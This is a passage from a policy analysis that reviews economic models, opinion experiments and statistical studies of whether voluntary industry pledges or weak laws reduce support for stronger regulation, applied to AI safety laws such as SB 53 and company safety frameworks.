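Citizens lose nothing in this example, because the companies have to offer them as much as they would have gained from the fight. The companies gain if restraint costs them less than the law would. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which voluntary restraint leaves everyone at least as well off, once the costs of political influence are included. They also found that companies cut releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, rose.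 This finding supports the theory's claim that companies respond to political threats, but it doesn't show that the cuts prevented any law.

The reassuring conclusion about who gains depends on citizens judging the restraint correctly. If companies provide 2 and citizens believe it is worth 7, they don't organise and end up with 2 instead of 6. This mistake is easy to make about AI because most people can't tell a demanding safety framework from an empty one. The result also leaves out people who would benefit from a law but have no part in the decision to organise, such as future generations. And companies might withdraw their restraint after the campaign has broken up, when citizens would have to organise again. Malhotra and colleagues tested experimentally whether voluntary measures reduce people's demand for laws.

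### Waiting for companies to act

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* adds a regulator who can act without outside pressure. In Egorov and Harstad's model, the company can regulate itself or the regulator can impose rules at any time. Public rules cost both more than self-regulation does, because of inspections and paperwork. The company's first choice is no regulation, which is the regulator's last choice, but both prefer self-regulation to public rules.

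If the company could not regulate itself, the regulator would step in at once. When self-regulation is possible, the regulator prefers to wait if the company seems likely to act, and the company prefers to wait if the regulator seems unlikely to act. Neither can settle on a predictable plan, so each acts at a random time, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

The payoffs determine those rates. Let *s* be the regulator's yearly benefit from self-regulation and *q* the yearly cost of administering public rules. Complying costs the company *c* a year, plus *k* if the rules are public. With a discount rate of ρ, the company acts at a yearly rate of ρ(*s* − *q*)/*q* and the regulator at ρ*c*/*k*. If ρ = 5%, *s* = 10, *q* = 2, *c* = 4 and *k* = 1, both rates are 0.2. The average wait before one of them acts is then two and a half years, and self-regulation and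 public rules are equally likely.

If the cost of administering public rules rises from 2 to 5, the company's rate falls to 0.05 while the regulator's stays at 0.2. The wait lengthens to four years, and the chance that it ends in public rules rises from 50% to 80%. The higher cost makes public rules more likely because the regulator is willing to wait even for a company in little hurry, and the company takes advantage of this.

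The regulator gains nothing from the possibility of self-regulation, since the delay cancels out the savings. The company gains, because on average it does as well as if it had regulated itself on the first day and avoided the extra cost of public rules. Activists lose, because they get the same yearly benefit from either kind of regulation but have to wait for it. With the original numbers, waiting reduces the total value of that benefit by a ninth.

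Without a regulator, activists can put pressure on the company only by boycotting it. A boycott hurts both sides, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. The company may regulate itself to end or prevent a boycott, so the possibility of self-regulation makes activists better off and the company worse off, the reverse of what happens with a regulator. Egorov and Harstad cite Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell's plan to sink an oil storage facility. Shell's petrol sales in Germany fell by as much as 40%, and the company gave in after two months.

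When a regulator is present, a boycott does not make the company regulate itself sooner, but it does make public rules more likely, which is why activists accept the burden of boycotting. Nestlé, for instance, took no credible voluntary action after years of boycotts over its marketing of infant formula, but several governments intervened.

In this model, self-regulation therefore helps activists if nobody was going to regulate the company, and delays the benefit to them if a regulator would have acted at once. But Egorov and Harstad assume that self-regulation is permanent and gives activists the same benefit as public rules. AI companies' promises are usually weaker than the laws that critics want, and companies can revise them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. If a regulator waits for a promise that turns out to be weak or temporary, activists wait longer and get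 less than public rules would have given them.

### Today's reform as tomorrow's starting point

A weak law can also limit a later one by making the existing situation more tolerable. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, model two rounds of lawmaking. In each round, one politician proposes a policy and another, the veto player, accepts or rejects it. If the veto player accepts, the new policy becomes the status quo for the next round. An election between the rounds may replace either politician.

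The veto player accepts any proposal at least as close to their ideal as the status quo. If the ideal is *v* and the status quo is *s*, a supporter of reform can therefore get as far as 2*v* − *s*. On a scale of strictness where 0 is no regulation, a veto player whose ideal is 5 would accept anything up to 10 if the status quo is 0. If an earlier law has already moved policy to 4, the limit is 6. The limit falls, even though the veto player's opinions have not changed, because rejecting a strict bill now leaves a fairly acceptable law in place.

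Suppose today's veto player is a centrist with an ideal of 2, who would accept a law of up to 4. Supporters of strict rules, whose own ideal is 12, expect the veto player after the election to have an ideal of 5. They can get 6 later if they take 4 now, or 10 later if they hold out at 0. In the model, a politician's loss is the square of the distance between policy and his or her ideal, so holding out is better than taking 4 only if the later round matters more than two and a half times as much as the first. If there is only an even chance that the centrist will be replaced, the later round has to matter more than five times as much. This demanding condition could be met if the later law will last for decades.

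Holding out can also protect supporters from a backlash. Negative numbers stand for laws that protect the industry, such as a ban on state rules. Suppose the election produces a proposer who opposes regulation and a veto player with an ideal of −1. If the status quo is 0, the proposer could move policy to −2. If the status quo is 4, the proposer could move policy to −6, because the veto player dislikes the existing law much more.

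Opponents of reform can make the same calculations. Buisseret and Bernhardt show that an opponent may propose more reform than a supporter does if reformers are likely to hold power later and both sides care enough about the future. Suppose it is certain that the veto player with an ideal of 5 will take over and that a supporter will be proposing laws by then, and the later round counts six times as much as the first. A supporter proposing today will leave the law at 0 to get 10 later. An opponent with an ideal of −8 will propose a law of 4, to limit the later one to 6. This may be one reason an industry would back a weak law it would rather not have.

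They illustrate this with reforms of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament. In 1958 a Conservative government allowed people without hereditary titles to join it for life. Labour, which wanted more radical change, opposed the bill. Its leader complained that the bill gave the Lords a "cloak of respectability". Forty years later, a Conservative politician wrote that reforms of that period had protected the Lords from abolition. The example shows that politicians reason this way, but not that the Lords would otherwise have been abolished.

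Under some conditions, supporters should accept the law they can pass now. If the same centrist will hold the veto in both rounds, they gain nothing by waiting, because they won't be able to get a stronger law later. They should also act now if they expect deadlock after the election, since whatever they pass will probably stay in place. This is close to the argument for SB 53 as the best available law while Congress is unlikely to act.

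Buisseret and Bernhardt assume that a reform changes the status quo but not what politicians want or who wins elections, which rules out most of the ways a weak law could lead to a stronger one. Christiano and Dickens both thought that early measures might make strong rules more likely, which in the model means raising *v*, the veto player's ideal. A law of 4 reduces the limit on later reform from 10 to 6, but if it also raised the veto player's ideal from 5 to 8, the limit would be 12. An ideal of 7 would keep the limit at 10. In this model, a weak law leads to a stronger one only if it raises the veto player's ideal by more than half the distance that the law itself moves policy. A disclosure law might do that if it brought alarming incidents to light, but probably not if it produced only reassuring documents.

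### When pledges make a race safer

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) reaches a more favourable conclusion about voluntary measures. In its model, pairs of AI developers race for a large prize. Each developer can take safety precautions, which are costly and slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster that would wipe out everything it has gained. Developers copy the strategies of more successful ones, so profitable behaviour spreads.

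Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast. If the risk of disaster is above about 78%, developers choose safety without any rule. If it is below about 33%, they skip precautions, and as a group they are better off doing so. Between those figures, they would be better off if they were all careful, but careless behaviour spreads.

At a 50% risk, two careful rivals can each expect half a prize, adjusting for the length of the race and ignoring smaller costs and income. A careless developer facing a careful one can expect three-quarters of a prize, more than it would get by being careful. If both are careless, each can expect three-eighths, less than if both were careful.

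Punishing every careless developer would help at this level of risk. If the true risk were below 33%, it would do harm by discouraging risks worth taking. A regulator may not know the true risk in advance. Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to pledge to be careful. The pledge takes effect only if both rivals make it, and the rival or an outside institution punishes only developers that break it.

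The typical careful developer in this model is careful only towards rivals that have also pledged. A developer that refuses to sign therefore faces a careless opponent and expects three-eighths of a prize, instead of the half it could expect if it signed and kept its word. A developer that signs and then cheats loses speed as a punishment. In one case Han and colleagues examine, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 while the rival that punishes it slows from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the cheat behind. They find that, at intermediate levels of risk, such pledges produce much more careful behaviour than punishment alone. When the risk is low, developers remain free to take it.

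This result depends on the sanctions, whereas the voluntary commitments that AI companies have usually made carry no legal penalty of their own. In the model, rivals can also see who has been careless, and a pledge means the same thing to all of them, so no developer can sign up to a safety framework that requires nothing.

Freedom to take risks is valuable in this model partly because a disaster is assumed to harm only the developer that caused it. A group of developers can therefore reasonably accept a 30% risk in return for faster progress. If a disaster could kill members of the public, the acceptable risk would be far lower, and the argument against punishing all careless developers would be much weaker.

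The model also has no legislature, so a pledge can't displace a law. Han and colleagues compare pledges with two alternatives, having no rules and punishing all careless behaviour, so their result is evidence about the direct benefit of an enforceable pledge (*w* in the decision rule). Such a pledge could make developers much more careful and still persuade citizens that a law was no longer worth fighting for, as in the model by Maxwell and colleagues.

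## Experiments on whether small steps reduce support for larger ones

In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, citizens stop organising for a law once companies' voluntary restraint has made the law's extra benefit too small to justify the effort. Researchers can test whether real people respond this way by telling a randomly chosen group that companies have already acted and comparing its support for a law with that of people who weren't told. If support is lower in the group that was told, the weaker measure has crowded out support for the stronger one. This change in opinion leads to displacement only if legislators respond to it.

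### Pledges by a whole industry

Malhotra and colleagues ran the experiments most relevant to company pledges. For six environmental issues, they studied how learning about companies' voluntary action affected people's support for government regulation, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks.

The researchers studied voters, government officials, and activists, the last with the help of the National Audubon Society, an American bird conservation organisation. In all three groups, modest programmes weakened support for much stricter rules. Companies did not have to promise a great deal to have this effect, but the share of the industry taking part mattered.

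A drop in support among activists may hurt a law's chances more than a drop among voters, because legislators hear mostly from people who organise. One might also have expected a modest programme to satisfy committed conservationists least.

Whether every company participates matters to the 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies. Hubinger expected governments to deal well with an industry in which most companies had accepted a standard and a few were ignoring it. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported that support for regulation fell only when nearly all companies joined. In the published article, they described the effect more cautiously, as strongest when every company joined. If the earlier account is right, a few holdouts may be enough to sustain support for a law. A modest standard that every company accepts is more likely to reduce that support, and the White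 House accord of September 2026 came close to full participation.

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, infers from these results that shallow but coordinated action is also an industry's most efficient choice. Coordination keeps less scrupulous companies from gaining an advantage over their rivals, and the shared standard protects all of them from political pressure.

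*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports an experiment that used a Swiss national referendum on how the country's companies should behave in other countries. In a representative sample of 1,564 people, about 60% initially supported state intervention. Voluntary action by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. Whether AI companies' pledges reduce demand for a law may therefore depend on whether people believe them.

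### A modest policy alongside a strict one

Governments' own modest policies can also reduce support for stricter ones. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi 2021) reviews the evidence from climate policy, including experiments by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities. The researchers paired a carbon tax of $40 a ton with a nudge, a policy that steers people without limiting their choices. The nudge would have electricity companies enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The tax would reduce emissions far more, but it would cost people money.

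In the first experiment, participants imagined that they were policymakers. One group could choose the tax or nothing, while the other could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the first group, 70% chose the tax. In the second, only 55% chose it, alone or with the nudge, even though they could have had both. Some of the later experiments asked about the two policies one after the other and varied the order.

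| Experiment | Participants | Support for the carbon tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with the same wording | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat with the tax's costs spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs spelled out, new sample | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costs spelled out, nudge about pensions instead of energy | 400 | 44% | 44% |
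| One policy after the other | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| One after the other, alumni of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| One after the other, final test | 379 | 70% | 60% |
| Final test, with a statement that the nudge does little | 390 | 70% | 72% |

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the first experiment, the true drop was plausibly anywhere from 2 to 29 points, and chance could explain the smaller drop in the repeat. But support for the tax was lower whenever people considered the energy nudge, except when the researchers also told them how little the nudge would do or how the tax's revenue could be used. The average effect across the pooled environmental experiments is 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as small to moderate.

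If people simply disliked adopting two policies at once, the pension nudge should have reduced support for the carbon tax as much as the energy nudge did, but it had no effect. The researchers also found crowding out in pensions policy. Support for expanding Social Security, the American state pension, fell from 59% to 41% when people first considered a nudge towards private saving. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

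Training in public policy did little to prevent this effect. Among the alumni, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy, considering the nudge first reduced support for the carbon tax by 17 points. Support for expanding Social Security fell from 64% to 54%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Some crowding out is reasonable. A person choosing between the tax and nothing may accept the tax as the only way to make progress. Once a cheaper alternative is available, some people will decide that the tax isn't worth its extra cost. But the participants in these experiments underestimated how much the tax would add. Those in the first experiment rated the two policies about equally effective, and the alumni rated the nudge slightly more effective than the tax. They were like citizens in the Maxwell model who overrate companies' restraint and don't organise.

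### False assurance

A weak measure gives false assurance if it leads people to think a danger is under control when it is not. If false assurance is why support for a stronger measure falls, then telling people how little the weak measure achieves should restore that support.

In the final carbon tax experiment, 60% of participants supported the tax when they considered the nudge first. Support was 72% when the researchers added that the nudge would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. This warning hardly changed support for the nudge itself, which was 82% without it and 79% with it, so people could accept a modest policy, understand its limits and still want the stricter one.

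This is encouraging for Marcus's approach of supporting SB 1047 while stressing its limits. But the participants read the warning just before deciding, so the experiment doesn't show how long the warning's effect lasts.

False assurance explained only part of the effect. Telling participants that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes restored support equally well. Even participants who knew that the tax was more effective became less willing to adopt it once the nudge was available. The researchers suspect that a cheap option gives people an excuse not to pay for an expensive one, and that some people then exaggerate the cheap option's benefits. This would probably be less of a problem for an AI testing law, because AI companies would bear most of its direct cost.

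Raimi describes similar results from other experiments. In one, crowding out was strongest among people who thought voluntary energy savings had already made enough progress towards climate goals. In others, learning about geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit damage from warming) could weaken support for cutting emissions. Telling people that geoengineering could not solve the problem alone reduced or removed the effect. She concludes that crowding out is often small and that campaigners can avoid it, partly by being honest about how much a measure achieves.

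Whether attacking companies' pledges increases demand for a law is less clear. Kolcava surveyed 2,112 Swiss citizens of voting age in late 2019. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about voluntary action, either by retailers to reduce plastic waste or by car importers to sell cleaner cars. A third group read about the same voluntary action, followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating their environmental record. The retailers made a modest promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste.

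Compared with the neutral text, the accusation reduced people's belief in the effectiveness of the companies' voluntary measures by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. But on average, it barely changed support for either a reporting requirement or a law to reduce the use of the products.

There may have been little lost support to restore. In the car scenario, support for a reporting requirement was 0.24 points higher after the accusation than after the neutral text, and 0.27 points higher than after the voluntary action alone, so the voluntary action had reduced support by only about 0.03 points. Kolcava suggests that active public debate had already given people firm opinions on some of these issues. The effects that Malhotra and colleagues found may not carry over to issues that people have heard a lot about.

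The averages also combine political groups that responded differently. People on the left, and those most concerned about the environment, became less supportive of government intervention after reading about voluntary action, and the accusation did not raise their support above its starting level. On the right, support if anything rose after people read about voluntary action and rose further after the accusation. Kolcava treats these comparisons as exploratory, but they fit Malhotra and colleagues' result for activists, since in both cases the people whose support for a law fell were among its natural supporters.

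### When a small step raises support

Voluntary action can also draw attention to a problem or make a law seem more practical. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, David Dana and Janice Nadler ran two studies to test whether public support for a law changes after companies adopt a practice such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. Announcing these changes could increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's politics.

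This result is partly compatible with the findings of Malhotra and colleagues, who asked about rules much stricter than the companies' voluntary action. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the same practice the companies had adopted. A company's promise to publish its safety tests might therefore increase support for a disclosure law but reduce support for mandatory testing. That would fit Karnofsky's view that existing practices are the easiest to require.

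In an experiment described in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change*, people who read about private companies' climate efforts became more supportive of cutting emissions. This was especially true of moderates and conservatives, who saw private action as feasible and effective. But moderates and conservatives also became less concerned about climate change, which lowered their support for government policies. The two effects tended to cancel out, so measuring only the net change in support might have suggested that private action made no difference.

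An older psychological argument for starting small is that a person who agrees to a minor request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one later, which is known as the foot-in-the-door effect. Beaman and others found mixed results in a 1983 meta-analysis of experiments on this effect. It is also a loose analogy for legislation, because it concerns the same person answering two requests, usually about their own behaviour. A legislature that passes a disclosure law may have different members by the time it considers a testing bill.

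More recent work on environmental behaviour suggests when one step encourages another. Raimi cites a meta-analysis in which asking people to take one environmentally friendly action greatly increased their intention to take a second if the two were very similar, such as buying efficient light bulbs and buying efficient appliances. When the actions were dissimilar, one was more likely to discourage the other. Promoting plastic recycling to students, for instance, reduced their support for a fund to maintain a campus nature reserve.

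This can be reconciled with the carbon tax experiments, in which the energy nudge reduced support for the tax and the unrelated pension nudge did not, because two measures can address the same problem without seeming similar. Someone may see a nudge and a tax as alternative solutions to climate change, but see efficient light bulbs and efficient appliances as parts of one effort. Raimi notes that most research on similarity has compared pairs of behaviours, so it is uncertain whether the same pattern holds between a behaviour and a policy. Whether it holds between two laws is even less certain.

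The stated purpose of a measure can also affect support for later ones. Promoting energy-saving appliances as a way to protect the environment may make people more supportive of environmental policy, but promoting them as a way to save money can remove or reverse that effect. By analogy, advocates of a disclosure law might do less to weaken support for a later testing law if they describe disclosure as a first stage of oversight rather than a light-touch alternative to regulation, though no experiment has compared the two descriptions.

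There is better evidence that people like voluntary schemes with a built-in route to stronger rules. *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) asked 1,941 Swiss citizens to choose between pairs of policies on pesticides or the financing of fossil fuels, all of which combined voluntary action with government oversight. People preferred policies with strong monitoring and transparency, and policies that would trigger government intervention if the voluntary action failed. This shows that supporters of a partial measure can add such a trigger without making the measure less popular, but it doesn't show that the trigger prevents crowding out.

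### Would people respond the same way to AI rules?

No published experiment appears to test whether AI companies' pledges, or weak AI laws, reduce support for stronger AI laws. The closest evidence is a pair of survey questions. In a June poll of American voters reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% supported banning local data centres when the alternative was letting companies build them under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was standards. The institute notes that the wording of the ban was identical in both questions.

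The 19-point drop is as large as the biggest drop in the carbon tax experiments, but the two are not equivalent because voters in the poll had to choose one option or the other, whereas participants in the experiments could choose both policies. The standards were also a substantial alternative. In the poll's main questions, they would require companies to take security and safety measures against extreme risks, such as AI that helps create bioweapons or evades human control. Someone who wants mandatory standards may be pleased that support for a ban falls when standards are available, but Leahy and Alfour, who want AI development to stop, would see the same fall as crowding out.

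Americans' distrust of AI companies might limit how much the companies' pledges reduce support for laws. In August 2023, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. In the June 2026 poll, respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. That month, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that only 9% of 1,690 adults thought companies proposed AI regulations mainly to protect the public. If only credible voluntary action reduces support for a law, as in the Swiss referendum experiment, most AI pledges may not be credible enough to do so.

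But distrust may not much affect what people want from government. Kolcava's experiment made people more sceptical of companies' efforts but not much keener on regulation. Survey results on AI are mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies were generally less supportive of both softer and stronger AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. Both findings are correlational, so neither shows whether a pledge that made a company seem more trustworthy would change support for regulation.

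Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment, with less reassuring results than the American polls. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical AI policies that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Putting safety first made people about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy, while putting governments in charge made them only about 3 points more likely. If the effects add together, people would on average choose a company-run scheme that put safety first over a government-run one that put innovation first.

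Asking people only whether governments or companies should set the rules encourages them to express their distrust. When people choose between complete policies, the stated aim seems to matter more. Companies usually say their safety frameworks put safety first, so the frameworks may be more persuasive than the polls suggest. However, the result varied by country. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China favoured government control, people in Brazil slightly favoured the companies, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

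Distrust of companies protects people even less from false assurance by a weak law. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether an AI model was safe, so they might find a disclosure statute more reassuring than a company's promise to disclose the same information. An accord between companies and the White House could be more reassuring than the promise but less reassuring than the statute. The June polls came before the September accord, so they don't measure how people reacted to it.

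Many voters also seem willing to treat a federal law as a replacement for state ones. Half of those in the AI Policy Institute poll thought states should be free to regulate AI only until there is a federal law, while another 20% would put no time limit on state rules. Voters in the first group may have imagined a strong federal law, but some of them might still think states should stop regulating AI if Congress passed a weak one.

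*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports experiments on American elections in which some participants learned about political campaigns' deceptive uses of AI. They became more likely to support a complete halt to AI development and to put safety ahead of innovation. This is some evidence for Dickens's argument that disclosure laws could lead to stronger laws by revealing alarming behaviour. By the same reasoning, a steady supply of reassuring safety reports could make stronger laws less likely.

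Political divisions may also matter less for AI than they do for the environment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes concern about AI as bipartisan. In one of the election experiments, 39% of Republicans who had not read about deceptive campaigning supported an AI ban, compared with 28% of Democrats. The political differences found by Kolcava and by Dana and Nadler could therefore take another form in AI policy or not appear.

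### From survey answers to laws

Most of these experiments measured people's responses to imaginary policies within minutes. In real politics, a voter may never hear about a company's pledge, or may hear about it from a campaigner who calls it worthless. The effect could also fade before a legislature votes. But an industry can repeat its message for years, and an experiment in which people read one short text would miss the cumulative effect.

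None of the experiments measured how much a disclosure law changes a testing law's chance of passing, which the decision rule depends on. A 10-point fall in public support might defeat a bill that depended on a few undecided legislators but make no difference to one that leaders were never going to bring to a vote.

Kolcava and colleagues note that in Switzerland's referendum on companies' conduct abroad, a proposal for mandatory supply chain checks won a majority of the national vote but failed because it did not win in enough cantons. A modest shift in opinion in the right cantons could have changed the outcome.

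A lack of majority support does not seem to be the main obstacle to AI regulation in the United States. Voters in the AI Policy Institute poll preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Even if a pledge led a fifth of those supporters to prefer no regulation, standards would still lead by about 62% to 24%. Crowding out would probably do more harm by making people care less about the issue, or by affecting the activists who lobby for a law and the officials who write it. Malhotra and colleagues' results for activists and officials are therefore more worrying than their results for voters.

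Surveys may also miss a change in whom people hold responsible. Kolcava and colleagues found that when companies and other outside groups helped design an environmental policy, people considered parliament somewhat less responsible for the results. If voters reacted the same way to an agreement between AI companies and the government, they might still tell a pollster they wanted a testing law, but be less likely to blame their representatives for failing to pass one.

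## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

Opinion experiments can show that a pledge reduces people's support for a law, but they can't show what companies do after making the pledge. To find that out, researchers have followed voluntary programmes on food and toxic chemicals for years, measuring how much salt people ate, how much pollution factories released and how often government inspectors visited.

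### Salt in England

From 2003 to 2010, the Food Standards Agency, an independent government body, ran a programme to reduce how much salt people in England ate. Food companies took part voluntarily, but the agency set targets for 85 categories of food and monitored progress. Ministers repeatedly threatened to regulate if companies did not comply.

In 2011 the coalition government replaced this programme with the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies and other organisations chose from pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. The agency's salt targets for 2012 remained, but companies were to set later targets. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

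In 2019 Anthony Laverty and others published an interrupted time series study of the switch. This method fits one trend to the years before a change and another to the years after it, and extends the first trend to estimate what would have happened without the change. The data came from surveys in which adults collected their urine for 24 hours, the most reliable way to measure salt intake. Before the deal, daily intake was falling by 0.20 grams a year for men and 0.12 grams for women. Afterwards it fell by 0.11 grams a year for men and 0.07 grams for women.

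Salt intake kept falling, but only a little over half as fast as before. By 2014 men were eating about 0.27 grams more salt a day than if the old trend had continued. The researchers estimated, using a simulation of the English population, that the slower fall led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. They projected another 26,000 cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer by 2025 if the slower rate continued.

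The study compared England after 2011 with England before. Companies' decisions about whether to join could not distort the result, because the surveys sampled the whole adult population under 65. But anything else that changed around 2011 might explain the slowdown, and companies may already have made the easiest cuts. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, the salt in British breakfast cereals fell by 57% between 2004 and 2011. When Laverty's team assumed that the old trend would have levelled off anyway, their estimate of extra cardiovascular cases up to 2018 fell from 9,900 to 6,100.

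The data are also thin, with only five surveys. Only two of them represent the period after the change, and one of those was carried out in 2011 itself. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake* (2019), Alun Hughes of University College London said it was plausible to assume that the decline would have continued, but "impossible to verify". Tom Sanders of King's College London doubted the disease estimates, since high blood pressure develops over decades and the link between salt and stomach cancer is uncertain. The evidence for the slowdown is stronger than the evidence for how many people it made ill.

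Queen Mary University of London's *Increased salt intake in England from 2014-18* reports that average intake fell from 9.38 grams a day in 2003 to 7.58 in 2014, then rose to 8.39 by 2018. Laverty's team had assumed that intake would keep falling slowly. However, the deal was winding down for part of this period, and its last salt targets expired at the end of 2017, so some of the rise may be due to the lack of an active programme.

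An independent evaluation by Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, helps explain why the deal achieved so little. By 2017 the deal had 776 partner organisations, and most of the food and alcohol partners were private companies. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw it. The evaluators judged that the deal might have prompted 26% of the actions companies reported on food and 11% of those on alcohol. Companies were already doing most of the rest. These figures are judgements based on companies' own reports, because there was no baseline from before the deal.

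A pledge to do what a company already does has a direct benefit (*w* in the decision rule) close to zero. Knai and colleagues also suggest that taking part helped businesses delay regulation in some cases. That would be displacement, but they do not estimate how long the delays were or whether the rules would otherwise have passed. The deal didn't pacify every campaigner, as six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, publicly withdrew from its alcohol group before the launch.

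### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Public trust in the American chemical industry collapsed after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own goals and assessed its own progress, and a decade later the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

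King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other American chemical companies, using data from about 3,600 factories between 1987 and 1996. They took the toxic releases that American factories have to report every year, weighted them by toxicity, and allowed for each factory's size and type of product. Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier than other companies making similar products. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members.

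This does not prove that Responsible Care made its members worse, because companies that found it hard to reduce pollution may have been the keenest to join, and so would have improved slowly anyway. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time to account for such differences, and the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safer conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members.

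The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, with the decline speeding up after 1990. The acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care, which the industry total alone doesn't show. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, it did reduce pollution, but by shifting scrutiny from its own members to other companies.

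Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed self-selection by studying companies that owned several plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to join for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. Comparing plants on this basis between 1988 and 2001, they found no reduction in pollution from joining. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, was 7–9% higher than that of comparable plants. The average plant was reducing this figure by about 6% a year, so joining set a plant back by roughly a year.

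The comparison is biased if cleaning up in New Jersey makes it cheaper for Dow to clean up in Louisiana, and the researchers could check for this only indirectly.

Another study by the same two economists, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that joining Responsible Care reduced accidents. This is compatible with their less favourable finding on pollution, since the programme had separate codes for safety and pollution. Members may have followed the safety codes more closely because they had more to lose from accidents. An explosion damages the company's own plant and can put the whole industry in the news, while routine emissions appear in a database that few people read.

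### The 33/50 programme and government inspections

Unlike the two programmes above, the 33/50 programme shows directly what happened to government oversight. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1991, asking companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The targets were not enforceable. Of the 10,167 companies the EPA eventually invited, 1,294 joined.

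*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) compared manufacturers that joined the voluntary programme with those that had been eligible in 1991 but stayed out, using a sample of 319. Participants had almost seven times as many employees on average. They were also more likely to have faced enforcement action under clean air law in the previous two years (42%, against 10% of non-participants). The EPA said that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement, but the companies with the most to gain from such relief were the most likely to join.

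Participants do seem to have received less scrutiny from regulators. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 participation had reduced inspections by between 26% and 37%, depending on the model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%. These estimates are relative to what similar companies could expect outside the programme. In the raw figures, the share of participants' facilities inspected in a given year fell only from 32% to 30%, while the share for non-participants rose from 25% to 28%. Regulators may have shifted some of their attention to other companies instead of doing less overall.

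Self-selection could bias this result too. A company that joined after unusually heavy scrutiny from inspectors might have had fewer visits later anyway. Innes and Sam controlled for earlier inspections and enforcement and found no statistical sign of this bias, but they could not observe everything regulators knew about a company.

Whether easing off was a mistake depends on what happened to pollution. Innes and Sam estimate that joining reduced participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. They corrected for self-selection by modelling each company's chance of joining. Participants had made smaller proportional cuts than non-participants before the programme began, so they weren't simply taking credit for past progress, though they may have had more easy cuts left.

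Other researchers disagree. Khanna and Damon (1999) put the effect below 19%. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued that the effect disappeared once they allowed for changes over time that affected all companies. They studied the question again in 2011, using data on individual facilities. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list both analyses among those that find voluntary programmes ineffective, and say that researchers on each side argue "with equal conviction".

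If Innes and Sam are right, regulators gave up some oversight of participants and got much cleaner factories in return. Innes and Sam consider this a sensible bargain that also saves public money. Vidovic and Khanna's findings would instead mean that regulators relaxed their oversight of some of the largest polluters and got nothing in return. The inspection record alone can't show whether regulators made a good trade or let the programme displace stronger safeguards.

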